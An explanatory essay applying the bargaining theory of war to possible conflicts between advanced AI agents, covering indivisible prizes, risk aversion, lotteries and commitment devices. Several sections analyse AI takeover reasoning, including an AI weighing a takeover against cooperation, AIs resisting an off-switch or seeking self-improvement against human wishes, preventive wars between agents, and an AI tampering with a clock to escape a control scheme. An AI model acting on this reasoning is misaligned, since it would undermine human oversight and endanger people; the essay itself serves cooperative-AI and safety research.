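# Indivisible stakes and the costs of war: conflict between AI agents compared with war between states

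## What is an indivisible issue, and does it explain why rational parties fight?

Issue indivisibility means that a dispute has only a few possible outcomes, none of which both sides prefer to fighting. The usual example is a contested throne, which only one claimant can get. The term comes from the bargaining theory of war, in which political scientists treat war as a failed negotiation and ask why the negotiation failed. They developed the theory for states, but it applies to any two parties that can bargain, can fight, and lose something by fighting. The theory is therefore a natural starting point for thinking about advanced AI agents, which might one day compete for a kind of lasting control that is hard to share.

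### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments fight instead of making a deal first. War is destructive, so once it is over, both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without fighting, and rational governments can see this beforehand. Fearon thought that several familiar explanations did not answer this question, including that no world government forbids war and that a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses. A state that expects to gain from a war may gain still more from a deal.

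Suppose two parties are bargaining over $100, which they can keep if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither will take less than $30, and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. These deals are possible because war would cost the two parties $40 in total.

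The same reasoning works for other odds. Call the sides A and B, let the prize be worth 1, and let p be A's chance of winning a war. Let cA and cB be each side's costs of war, on the same scale as the prize. War is then a costly lottery, worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a settlement that gives it a share x of the prize to war if x is above p − cA, and B prefers the settlement if x is below p + cB. The shares between those two points form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, unless one end falls below 0 or above 1. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so two states that care little about a prize have high costs even if the war would do little damage.

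Fearon needs three assumptions to get this result. First, p must have a true value, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side can be risk-seeking, because a party that prefers an even chance of everything to a sure half might turn down a fair split. He doubts that many leaders have had such tastes, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the prize must be divisible, so that the sides can always pick some x inside the range.

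Two of his three explanations for war do not require an indivisible prize. One is private information, meaning knowledge of one's own strength or willingness to fight that the other side lacks. If each party to the $100 dispute feels sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff or to hide a strength that works best as a surprise. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians, because they had no reason to believe what it said about its own army, and explaining its war plan might have spoiled the plan.

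The other explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, so the other doesn't trust that side to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Expected shifts in power can put states in a similar position.

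### A prize with only two outcomes

If the $100 is instead a single banknote that nobody can break into smaller notes, there are only two possible settlements, and each leaves one side with nothing. War is worth $30 to each side, so the side that would get nothing prefers to fight. The bargaining range still runs from $30 to $70, but neither settlement falls inside it.

When the prize is divisible, both sides prefer some deal to war even if war costs little. With the banknote, such a deal exists only if war is costly enough. If war cost each side $60, fighting would be worth minus $10, and either side would sooner give up the note than fight for it, though they might still quarrel over which of them should. In the general notation, both settlements are worse than war for the side that gets nothing only when cA is smaller than p and cB is smaller than 1 − p. Fearon argues informally that low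 costs of fighting, together with bad luck, could make a war over such an issue rational.

His example is the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, which grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. But he does not find it wholly convincing, and he gives several reasons to think that states can usually get around indivisibility. Most disputes between states have many parts, so a government can give way on one and gain on another. States can also make side payments, which compensate the other side with money, goods or a concession elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. In the banknote case, the side that takes the note could pay the other $50, which would make the prize divisible again.

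If money can't settle a dispute, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. Students still learn a version of this view. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* presents indivisibility as an explanation of war in theory but not in practice, because side payments are available.

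Fearon accepts that states often fail to use these devices. In 1870, doubtless nobody thought of having the two royal houses alternate on the Spanish throne, with three years for one and one year for the other. The scheme would have broken too many conventions to work inside Spain. Similarly, princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, but leaders found this much harder after the rise of nationalism. He contrasts the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War. Governments had more to fear from their own publics if they divided a province in 1919 than in 1815, though drawing the line was no harder. Fearon concludes that many disputes are indivisible in effect, more likely because of domestic politics than because of the issues themselves.

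### Powell's lottery

Fearon mentioned lotteries only briefly, as one way around the problem among several. In 2006 another political scientist, Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, built a more radical argument on them. He writes the cost of war as d, the fraction of the prize that the fighting destroys. Suppose that a territory must go whole to A or to B, that A would win a war with probability p = 0.7, and that d = 0.2. War then gives the sides these expected values:

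- A: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- B: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

A side that hands over the territory gets zero, so neither will concede. But they could draw lots with the same odds as the war, which would give A an expected 0.7 and B an expected 0.3. Both would do better than by fighting, and their combined gain of 0.2 is the amount the war would have destroyed.

The odds need not be 70 to 30. Any draw that gives A a chance of winning between 0.56 and 0.76 is better than war for both sides. This restores the bargaining range, but the sides now divide chances instead of land.

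Powell shows that this holds well beyond the example. However complicated a contest is, it gives each side some probability of prevailing and imposes some expected loss along the way. A random draw with the same probabilities and no loss is better for both sides, even if they are risk-seeking, because they get the same gamble without the damage. The proof requires both sides to agree on the odds. If they disagree badly enough, they may find no draw that both accept, but then the obstacle to agreement is private information.

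Powell argues that states do not draw lots for provinces because they cannot bind themselves to the result. He compares the situation to a contract dispute. Arbitration costs less than a lawsuit, so parties whose chances are about the same either way prefer it, provided it is binding. If the loser can go to court afterwards, they gain little from arbitration. Similarly, a state that loses a draw still has its army and can fight for the province anyway. This is a commitment problem by the ordinary definition, and Powell concludes that there are two rationalist explanations for war, not three.

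Fearon had already described a case in which a lack of trust could be mistaken for indivisibility. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

How much Powell's conclusion matters depends partly on how we classify the causes of war. He shows that indivisibility alone cannot explain a war between parties who agree on the odds and can commit to the result of a lottery. When parties cannot do both, indivisibility may still explain much of why they fight, because a lottery always leaves one side with nothing, whereas a split of divisible land can leave both with enough that neither wants to fight.

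### Holy places and homelands

Some scholars of religious and ethnic conflict, such as Ron Hassner, give indivisibility a much larger role than Fearon or Powell does. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis quotes Hassner's view that a place becomes permanently sacred once believers have identified a religious presence there, and that negotiation and compromise cannot resolve the conflicts that follow. Sosis accepts that temples, cemeteries and ritual objects are generally indivisible. But he thinks sacred land is different, because believers hold sacred an abstract idea of the land that may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute. For example, successive Israeli governments from 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there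 in 2005.

Powell replies to Hassner that even if a site can't be physically divided, the two sides could hold a lottery for it, which both should prefer to war. His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that losing a shrine by lottery is no worse than losing it in battle. A believer may think it much worse, because agreeing to the lottery means agreeing to gamble with the shrine. Sosis cites psychological research in which sacred values outweighed economic incentives, which gives this objection some support.

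Suppose that agreeing to a lottery itself lowers each side's payoff. In the example above, some lottery is still better than war for both sides as long as the two reductions add up to less than 0.2, the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If they add up to more, the sides have no commitment problem, because there is no lottery that both would prefer to war. Powell's proof does not rule this out, because the payoffs in it depend only on who ends up with the prize and how much of it survives.

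In *Constructing Indivisibility*, Goddard (2009) objects that rational choice theorists "assume away" the problem. She also criticizes scholars who trace indivisibility directly to religion or ethnicity, because politicians can use identity strategically. She argues instead that indivisibility arises from how negotiators justify their claims. Politicians choose rhetoric that appeals to their audiences at home and undercuts their opponents. That rhetoric can then lock them into positions from which they cannot recognize the other side's claim as legitimate, making territory they might have divided indivisible. In her earlier article, *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she applies this explanation to Ulster, arguing that its indivisibility resulted from how the parties competed for support over Irish self-rule and was not inevitable.

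Goddard and Powell disagree less than they seem to, because she explains how an issue becomes indivisible and he asks what follows once it has. Her account is also close to Fearon's remark about domestic politics, but much more detailed. It suggests that nobody proposes the lottery partly because a leader who has told the public that the enemy has no rightful claim can hardly offer that enemy a 30 percent chance. Fearon deliberately set such pressures aside by treating each state as a single actor.

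Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that ethnic war is likely when a minority demands independence for the territory it occupies and the state regards that territory as indivisible. If either condition is absent, the two can make a deal. The minority sees its homeland as part of its identity, and so not as something to exchange. A state that rules many minorities fears that independence for one will encourage the others, so it may fight to keep even a poor region that drains its budget.

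Toft tests this partly by comparing Chechnya with Tatarstan between 1991 and 1994. The Chechens, who were concentrated in one region, demanded independence, and war followed. The Tatars, who were dispersed, asked only for greater autonomy, and there was no war. Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both cases, so the comparison is better evidence about what leads minorities to demand independence than about the effect of indivisibility itself.

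Toft also answers the argument from side payments. Even if a minority could in principle take money or autonomy instead, one still has to explain why some groups accept such offers and others do not. She writes that Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused them. In a passage that Sosis quotes, she maintains that unless beliefs about a sacred homeland are fairly easy to change, there is no good reason to treat them differently from natural indivisibility, even though people created those beliefs and might in theory undo them.

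A refusal does not refute Powell, though, because the Chechens may have found the offer too small or doubted that Moscow would honor it, and the second possibility is his own explanation. The fear of precedent is harder for him to explain. If Moscow had drawn lots for Chechnya, other republics could have asked for a draw too, but a war might discourage them from asking. A state with that worry may therefore prefer a war to a draw at the same odds. Fearon can account for this, since he allows that a state may fight one opponent to build a reputation with others who cannot tell how willing it is to fight. But that would make the problem one of private information, whereas Powell treats it as one of commitment.

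## Would AI agents compete for something that cannot be shared?

Most of what AI agents might want is easier to divide than the thrones, shrines and homelands that states quarrel over. Two agents could split compute (the processing power that AI systems run on) chip by chip, and they could split energy, money and space even more finely. If such agents have disputes over something they cannot divide, the reason is probably how they value their shares, or the power that a larger share gives one agent over another.

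Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives an example that could involve either states or AI agents. In it, rivals compete for a very powerful system for training AI, and whoever has it will eventually be able to dominate the world. They could split its compute, but the parts might be no more powerful than the training systems they already own. Hendrycks concludes that it may be rational to fight for the whole. The book's online companion, *Conflict*, also lists indivisibility as one of three factors that might lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating.

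A rival could reject half of that system because half is too little for its goals, or because half would put it no further ahead of anyone else.

### Goals that need more than half

Suppose two AI agents are bargaining over a stock of compute, and each needs 60 percent of it to achieve anything. The stock is in effect indivisible, because only one agent can get enough. An even split is useless to both, while a fair lottery for the whole stock gives each an even chance of success. This looks like an ideal case for Powell's argument that a lottery is better for both sides than a war with the same odds.

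But his argument assumes that war destroys some of what the winner values, and here it may not. If war destroys 20 percent of the compute, the winner still has 80 percent, which is more than it needs. Each agent then has a one-in-two chance of success whether they fight or draw lots. They have no reason to prefer the lottery unless war has some other effect they want to avoid, such as a risk of ruining both. Fighting becomes pointless only if war would destroy more than 40 percent of the compute, because even the winner would have too little left.

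Goals like this don't have to lead to a dispute. Agents can take turns using compute more easily than states can take turns governing a province, so two agents could each have all the chips half of the time. That would satisfy an agent that needs 60 percent of the chips at once, but not one that needs 60 percent of everything the chips will ever produce. If each agent needs only 40 percent, an even split satisfies both.

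An agent's values determine how willing it is to gamble, and the threshold is an extreme case of this. The table compares four kinds of agent on a scale where having everything is worth 1. It assumes that the two sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and that a war would destroy a fifth of the resources (d = 0.2).

| Both agents are | Value of a share x | Value of war | Value of a fair lottery | Share that each demands to avoid war |
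|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.45 | 0.50 | more than 0.20 |
| Risk-neutral | x | 0.40 | 0.50 | more than 0.40 |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 0.32 | 0.50 | more than 0.57 |
| In need of 60 percent | 0 below 0.6, otherwise 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | at least 0.60 |

Two risk-averse agents can settle on almost any split between 20:80 and 80:20. Two risk-seeking agents each demand more than 57 percent, so no split satisfies both and the resource is in effect indivisible. They also gain the most from replacing the war with a lottery. A risk-seeking agent can still make a deal with a risk-averse one, because their minimum shares of 57 and 20 percent add up to less than 100.

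### Would AI agents be risk-averse?

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI unsure whether it could defeat humanity has less reason to fight than a very powerful one, because it has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could get by cooperating. He later argued, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, that very different goals all make an agent risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) Such an agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win.

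The reasoning is clearest in a talk on their joint work by Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. She considers AIs that want as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a cap:

- If the cap is low, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10 percent chance of the whole, because a trillionth is already enough to reach the cap.
- If the cap is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI takes the gamble, which is worth a hundred billion times as much on average.
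- If the cap is far higher still, the AI's best hope is that physics turns out to allow access to vastly more resources. It will put what it has into experiments, and since ten times the resources do not make it ten times as likely to find such physics, it may again be fairly risk-averse.

On this account an AI is risk-neutral only if its goals happen to be about as large as the prize. But this is an argument about which goals are possible, and developers' training methods might heavily favor some goals over others. Shulman and Salamon were also considering conflict between an AI and humans, and Salamon mentioned the case of several AIs only as a possible extension. The basic point seems to apply there too, since two agents that would each be content with a trillionth of the universe have little reason to fight.

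Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that AI companies train AIs to be risk-averse instead of assuming that they will be. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would turn down any offer of less than half of it. Forethought would prefer AIs that value w dollars at roughly 1 − e^(−0.01w), a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. An AI with those values would cooperate for about $394, even if it had a 50 percent chance of taking over and thought it only 51 percent likely that humans would pay what they promised.

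The sum can be so small because the curve has an upper limit. This AI values the whole universe hardly more than a few hundred dollars, so it mostly compares the chance that humans will pay with the chance that a takeover will succeed. Between two AI agents, strong risk aversion would make the size of each share almost irrelevant, but each agent would still need to trust the other to keep the deal. An agent with a 90 percent chance of winning a war would refuse any deal that it thought less than 90 percent likely to hold, however generous the terms.

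Nobody yet knows which row of the table will describe advanced AI agents. Forethought suggests that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their present systems are. It also discusses how risk aversion might fade, because many risk-averse agents do better by acting as if they were risk-neutral when they face the same gamble repeatedly. That worry seems less serious here, because a contest for lasting control would probably happen only once.

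### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest candidate for an indivisible prize is control. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Splitting such a lead may eliminate it. If two equally skilled agents each hold half of the world's chips, neither can dominate the other, and no other division would let both dominate.

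The proceeds of control can be divided. An agent that came to dominate the world could give its rival 45 percent of all energy and space. In the example above, a risk-neutral rival would prefer that to a war, which is worth only 40 percent to it. A side payment only has to be worth more than the recipient expects to get by fighting, so Hendrycks is too strict in writing that side payments settle an indivisible dispute only if they are worth more than the disputed good.

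The payment comes out of the prize, so the winner can make it only after winning. By then the losers cannot force it to pay, because if they could, it would not dominate them. The rivals may mind one agent's dominance much less than having to rely on its promises afterwards. If they could believe those promises, most of them would have little reason to fight.

Most writers on AI conflict accordingly follow Powell in treating indivisibility as a commitment problem. A footnote in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions it as a third cause of conflict but notes Powell's objection, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adopts his view of a lottery for a holy site. Even Hendrycks, who describes indivisibility much as Fearon did and does not discuss lotteries, classes it as a commitment problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also emphasizes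 trust, because agents that are reliable from day to day may still come under extreme pressure to betray each other when the stakes are high.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sets aside agents whose preferences are entirely opposed, and these are a real exception. Anything that hurts one helps the other equally, so war cannot be bad for both, and they have nothing to bargain about. This exception applies only when the opposition is total. Two agents that want incompatible laws for the whole world can still bargain if both would also dislike seeing much of it destroyed.

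### When does a coming shift in power lead to war?

If the trouble with a decisive advantage is that its future holder cannot make a believable promise, then it is an extreme case of a shift in power, which Powell analyzes in the same article as the lottery. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched now, and that B expects A's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.5 to 1. Both are patient, meaning that they care about the future almost as much as the present. B compares two options:

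- If B fights now, it wins half the time and gets what the war leaves, so it expects 0.5 × (1 − d).
- If B waits, A will be sure of winning and could get 1 − d by force. A will accept no less, so B gets at most d.

With d = 0.2, B expects 0.4 from fighting and at most 0.2 from waiting, so it attacks. With d = 0.4, it expects 0.3 from fighting and at most 0.4 from waiting, so it can do better by waiting. The two options are equal when d is one third, so a war is worth starting if it would destroy less than a third of the prize.

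Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the rise in the rival's chance of winning, times (1 − d), exceeds d, where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. The rise has to exceed about 0.11 if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 0.25 if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot increase by more than 1.

This depends on B's patience, because B may enjoy the whole prize for one period before the shift comes. With d = 0.2 and a rise from 0.5 to 1, war is certain only if B values each period more than 75 percent as highly as the one before. An AI that cared mainly about the near future would be less likely to start a preventive war. Salamon mentions a similar way to keep an AI under human control, by making it care so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. She adds that this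 would be tricky, since the AI might tamper with the clock its designers used.

The one-third figure may also be too optimistic. Powell keeps d the same before and after the shift, and B gains by waiting only because A wants to avoid the damage of a war. A decisive advantage might remove that wish. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that fighting harms the stronger side less and less as the gap in power becomes extreme, and compares the limit to people stepping on anthills. If A could eventually defeat B without being harmed, B would get nothing by waiting, so it should fight now unless the war would destroy everything.

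### Deals that themselves shift power

The philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to a possible war between AI and humanity. He does not count indivisibility among the main causes of such a war, but he describes two disputes that are nearly indivisible because any compromise would change the balance of power.

Goldstein considers two disputes between AIs and humans. The first is over whether an AI may improve itself. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater abilities, so AIs would probably want this right, and humans would have reason to refuse it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited improvement would shift some power to the AI. The second dispute is over an off-switch, which would weaken any AI that accepted it. He compares both cases to the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967, which gives a military advantage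 to whoever holds it.

Another part of Powell's article suggests that self-improvement is the easier of the two to settle. He discusses a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength. Fearon found that the weaker state never fights if small concessions change the odds only slightly, even though each concession invites a further demand. The stronger state keeps its demands just small enough that the weaker one does no worse by conceding than by fighting. In Powell's version, war is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when d = 0.2. He finds a shift that large implausible for territory.

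An agreement that let an AI improve itself in small steps could work the same way if each step turned out to be as small as the parties expected, but they might not be able to tell whether it would. Goldstein cites evidence that AI models sometimes gain abilities suddenly as developers train them with more compute, and he worries that self-improving AIs could improve faster and faster. Hendrycks's training system raises the same issue. Rivals can bargain over compute a few chips at a time if power grows smoothly with it, but not if having a certain number of chips would suddenly make one of them dominant.

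An off-switch is harder to introduce gradually. An agent with an even chance of winning a war would have almost no chance after handing its rival a working switch. Two AI agents could stay equal by exchanging switches, but then whichever pressed first would win. Powell also gives a condition for this case. Let f be the amount by which attacking first raises a side's chance of winning, and by which waiting for the other's attack lowers it. No division of the prize is safe from attack if 2f × (1 − d) exceeds d. With the two switches, striking first turns an even chance into a certainty, so f is 0.5 and the condition holds whenever d is below one half. Switching off a rival would probably destroy far less than half of the prize.

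### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

This matters less if no agent could get far enough ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what it would take for the first state with a superintelligent AI to gain a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to increase the state's military capability extremely quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate. And rivals might stop the project if they could see early on where it was heading.

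Katzke and Futerman accept these conditions only for the sake of argument, to show that a race to build such an AI would be dangerous on the racers' own assumptions. One danger they describe is that a state expecting to lose the race has a reason to attack its rival's data centers and chip factories first, which closely fits Powell's condition. Their analysis is about states. An AI agent without nuclear weapons or anything comparable would be easier to dominate than a state, but one that could copy itself to many places might be harder to eliminate.

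Slow progress would help mainly by giving rivals time to keep up. If B cannot keep up, a slow shift is not much safer than a fast one when the agents are patient enough. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 over ten periods instead of one, again with d = 0.2. B can still expect at most 0.2 in the long run if it waits, compared with 0.4 if it fights at the start. A government focused mostly on the next few years might let such a shift happen, but an AI agent with goals for the distant future might not. B is also worse off than the weaker state in Fearon's territorial model. That state could refuse each concession, whereas here A grows stronger whether B agrees or not.

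A temporary lead could be just as dangerous. Suppose A is sure of winning now but expects its chance to fall back to 0.5. By Powell's condition, A then has the same reason to attack that B had before, as long as war would destroy less than a third of the prize. If B foresees this, it has a reason to attack before A takes the lead.

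## Could AI agents settle an indivisible dispute by lottery?

An agent that wins lasting control can promise to share the proceeds, but nobody can later force it to keep that promise. A lottery avoids this problem because the winner owes the loser nothing. But a lottery works only if the loser lets the winner take the prize, even though the loser still has the means to fight for it.

To settle a dispute by lottery, two agents would have to agree on the odds, draw a number that neither can rig, and hand over the prize to the winner.

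### The draw and the handover

Holding the draw is the easy part. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how a divorced couple in different cities could decide over the phone who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a secret number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it that he cannot unscramble. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob can check that she has not switched it.

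A similar method works for other odds. For a 70 to 30 draw, each agent locks in a digit from 0 to 9, as Alice did with her number. They then reveal the digits and add them, and A wins if the last digit of the sum is 6 or less. If either agent picks its digit at random, all ten possible last digits are equally likely, so the other cannot improve its chances.

Blum also provided for a judge who can force the parties to finish if one dislikes the result and walks away, but two agents competing for control of the world would have no such judge.

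In the earlier example, with p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, both sides prefer the lottery to war before the draw. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.24 to it. If A loses, it has an even stronger reason to go back on the deal, because a war is worth 0.56 to it. If both sides expect the loser to fight, the lottery does not prevent war.

A penalty for refusing could keep both sides to the deal, but it would have to exceed 0.24 for B and 0.56 for A, so A, the stronger side, has to put more at risk. The penalty must also still apply after a war, because a deposit does little to deter A if A can take it back by winning.

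The alternative is to ensure that the loser cannot fight effectively. If losing the draw cut B's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.05, fighting would be worth only 0.04 to B, and a small penalty would deter B. Control is in this respect easier to settle by lottery than a province, because the loser can do little once its rival has a decisive strategic advantage.

The danger therefore comes between the draw and the handover. The agents could avoid it by giving up their weapons before the draw, when both still prefer the lottery to war, but they would then need a custodian that both trusted to pass everything to the winner.

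### What binding promises could achieve

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each choose to fight or to relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by fighting, so both fight. No single outcome gives both more than 2, but a fair draw to decide who relinquishes would give each 5 on average.

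The players can get this 5 if each hands its decision to a device that it cannot overrule. A device contains a description of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both devices contain the same lottery, they add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the result as the draw. If the lotteries differ, both devices make their fallback move, which here is to fight. A player that submits a different lottery therefore gets at most 2. It also cannot gain by choosing its number strategically, because the other player's number is random.

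Kalai and colleagues prove that suitable devices exist for any two-player game with finitely many moves. The devices can produce any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself without the other's cooperation. Each such result is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

The promises have to be conditional, because a rival that had promised nothing could exploit a player that promised unconditionally to give up the stake. They also have to be unbreakable, since the loser of the draw would still rather fight. Kalai and colleagues study what is mathematically possible and leave open which devices for making such promises could exist in real life.

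The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the theorem in an appendix that tries to list every reason why rational agents might end up in a conflict that all of them would rather avoid. If a game has only such equilibria, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The agents have private information that they cannot or will not disclose.
- They cannot commit to a deal.
- The prize is indivisible and they cannot randomize.

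Powell would treat indivisibility as a commitment problem. The Center lists it separately because the theorem requires shared randomness as well as commitments. Agents with only two possible outcomes and no way to draw lots could not compromise, even if they kept every promise.

It is hard to see how AI agents would be unable to hold a lottery. Any two agents that can exchange locked digits can draw lots, and the players in the theorem produce their shared randomness from the numbers in their own devices. An agent might refuse to gamble, as a believer might refuse to gamble over a shrine, but it could still hold the lottery. Powell's classification therefore leaves out very little when applied to AI agents.

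### Tools that states lack

AI agents might be able to build something close to these devices. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood the agent's commitments. Two agents could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This successor could act as the custodian, collecting both sides' weapons before the draw and then serving the winner. A more limited option is for both sides to share custody of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that neither could run the model alone.

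Similar tools might help agents agree on the odds. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country that may be strong or weak and has a hidden weak point. It can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover the weak point.

Suppose a strong country would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and war costs each side 0.1. If the rival thinks the country is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.2 of the territory, which only a weak country would accept. A strong country refuses and fights, expecting 0.6. It could admit the inspectors and get an offer of 0.6, but the rival would then attack the weak point as well, so the strong country does better by keeping the inspectors out and going to war.

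Conditional disclosure removes this problem. The country reveals everything only if the rival has committed to offer a share equal to the country's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country then gets a share of 0.7 without a war, and the rival gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same idea to a lottery. One agent discloses its strength and any secret technology it cannot avoid revealing in the process, and the other commits to using this information only to set the odds. If the agents can copy themselves, the copies could inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. In 2022, DiGiovanni and Clifton described such abilities as beyond the systems of the time.

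If these tools worked, there would be strong reason to expect peace. Rival states have never had a world authority that all of them would trust with their weapons. But they, or their AI agents, might trust an AI system that could reliably follow fixed rules indefinitely. Each side could then permanently give up its weapons in return for a share of what is in dispute, or a chance of winning it, that reflected its strength. This could work even if their goals were completely incompatible, although the argument fails for agents that value a rival's losses for their own sake.

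The agents would not need perfect verification either. Suppose there is some chance that the custodian secretly works for the other side, in which case the side it betrays gets nothing. B still prefers the lottery to war if that chance is below 20 percent, because at 20 percent the lottery is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B, the same as war. The limit is also 20 percent for A, and for risk-neutral agents it always equals d.

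Agents that expect a very destructive war can therefore accept fairly weak safeguards. If war would destroy only 2 percent of the prize, each side would have to be 98 percent sure that the custodian would honor the result. If two agents each need 60 percent of a stock of compute, and the winner of a war would still have that much, neither could accept any risk of betrayal.

### Could they check each other in time?

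AI systems may become able to fight before they can verify each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict but not to design a successor or examine a rival's inner workings. Even if they could build a more transparent successor, the work might take so long that a rival pulled ahead. Rapid progress would give the agents more reason to negotiate, because it raises the stakes, but less time to do so.

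Inspection might also reveal too little. Having a model's weights is not enough to predict how it will behave, and one side might sabotage a joint successor without the other noticing. Each side would need to know that the copy it inspected matched the agent that would later act.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check how a developer trained a model. The parties rerun a small part of the training record in a data center that both trust and see whether it produces the expected weights. The paper estimated that this method was one to six years away and warned that there might be no way to rule out a different record that leads to the same weights.

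Even ordinary computer programs, which are much easier to read than weights, have been hard to analyze reliably. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Analyzing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

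In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such agents have been deceptive as well as cooperative. Agents may also find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025).

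*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to hold an agent to a contract without looking inside the agent. The agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent proves that the action respects its contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and the Airlock holds the family's passport and a 300-euro fee. The Airlock releases the fee once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained a visa, and the family cannot block the payment.

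They proved that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as certain assumptions about the system and outside services are true. They also wrote the framework and its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So far the framework covers only one agent under one contract, and they leave practical evaluation to later work.

An Airlock could in principle hold an indivisible prize and release it to the winner of a lottery. But it controls only the actions that pass through it, so it could not stop B from attacking with weapons B kept elsewhere, or from attacking the computers the Airlock runs on.

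Secure hardware has a similar limit. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents for an inventor and a buyer negotiate inside such hardware, so that the buyer learns the invention only if they make a deal. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) gave language models the seller's role in such a negotiation. This arrangement resembles conditional disclosure, but it protects a secret without disarming anyone. Joint successors that could take over both sides' weapons have still only been proposed.

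### Incompatible demands about the odds

Even if the agents could commit perfectly to a lottery, they would still have to agree on the odds. Both prefer a lottery to war if A's chance of winning is between 0.56 and 0.76, but within that range A would like 0.75 and B would like 0.57. They may fail to agree, just as they might over how to split land.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, describes how AI agents could fail to reach a deal. Each agent commits to a program that bargains for it and can respond to information about the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. But each agent may have to make some commitments before it knows the other's. If they commit to incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do without a deal, which may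 be to go to war.

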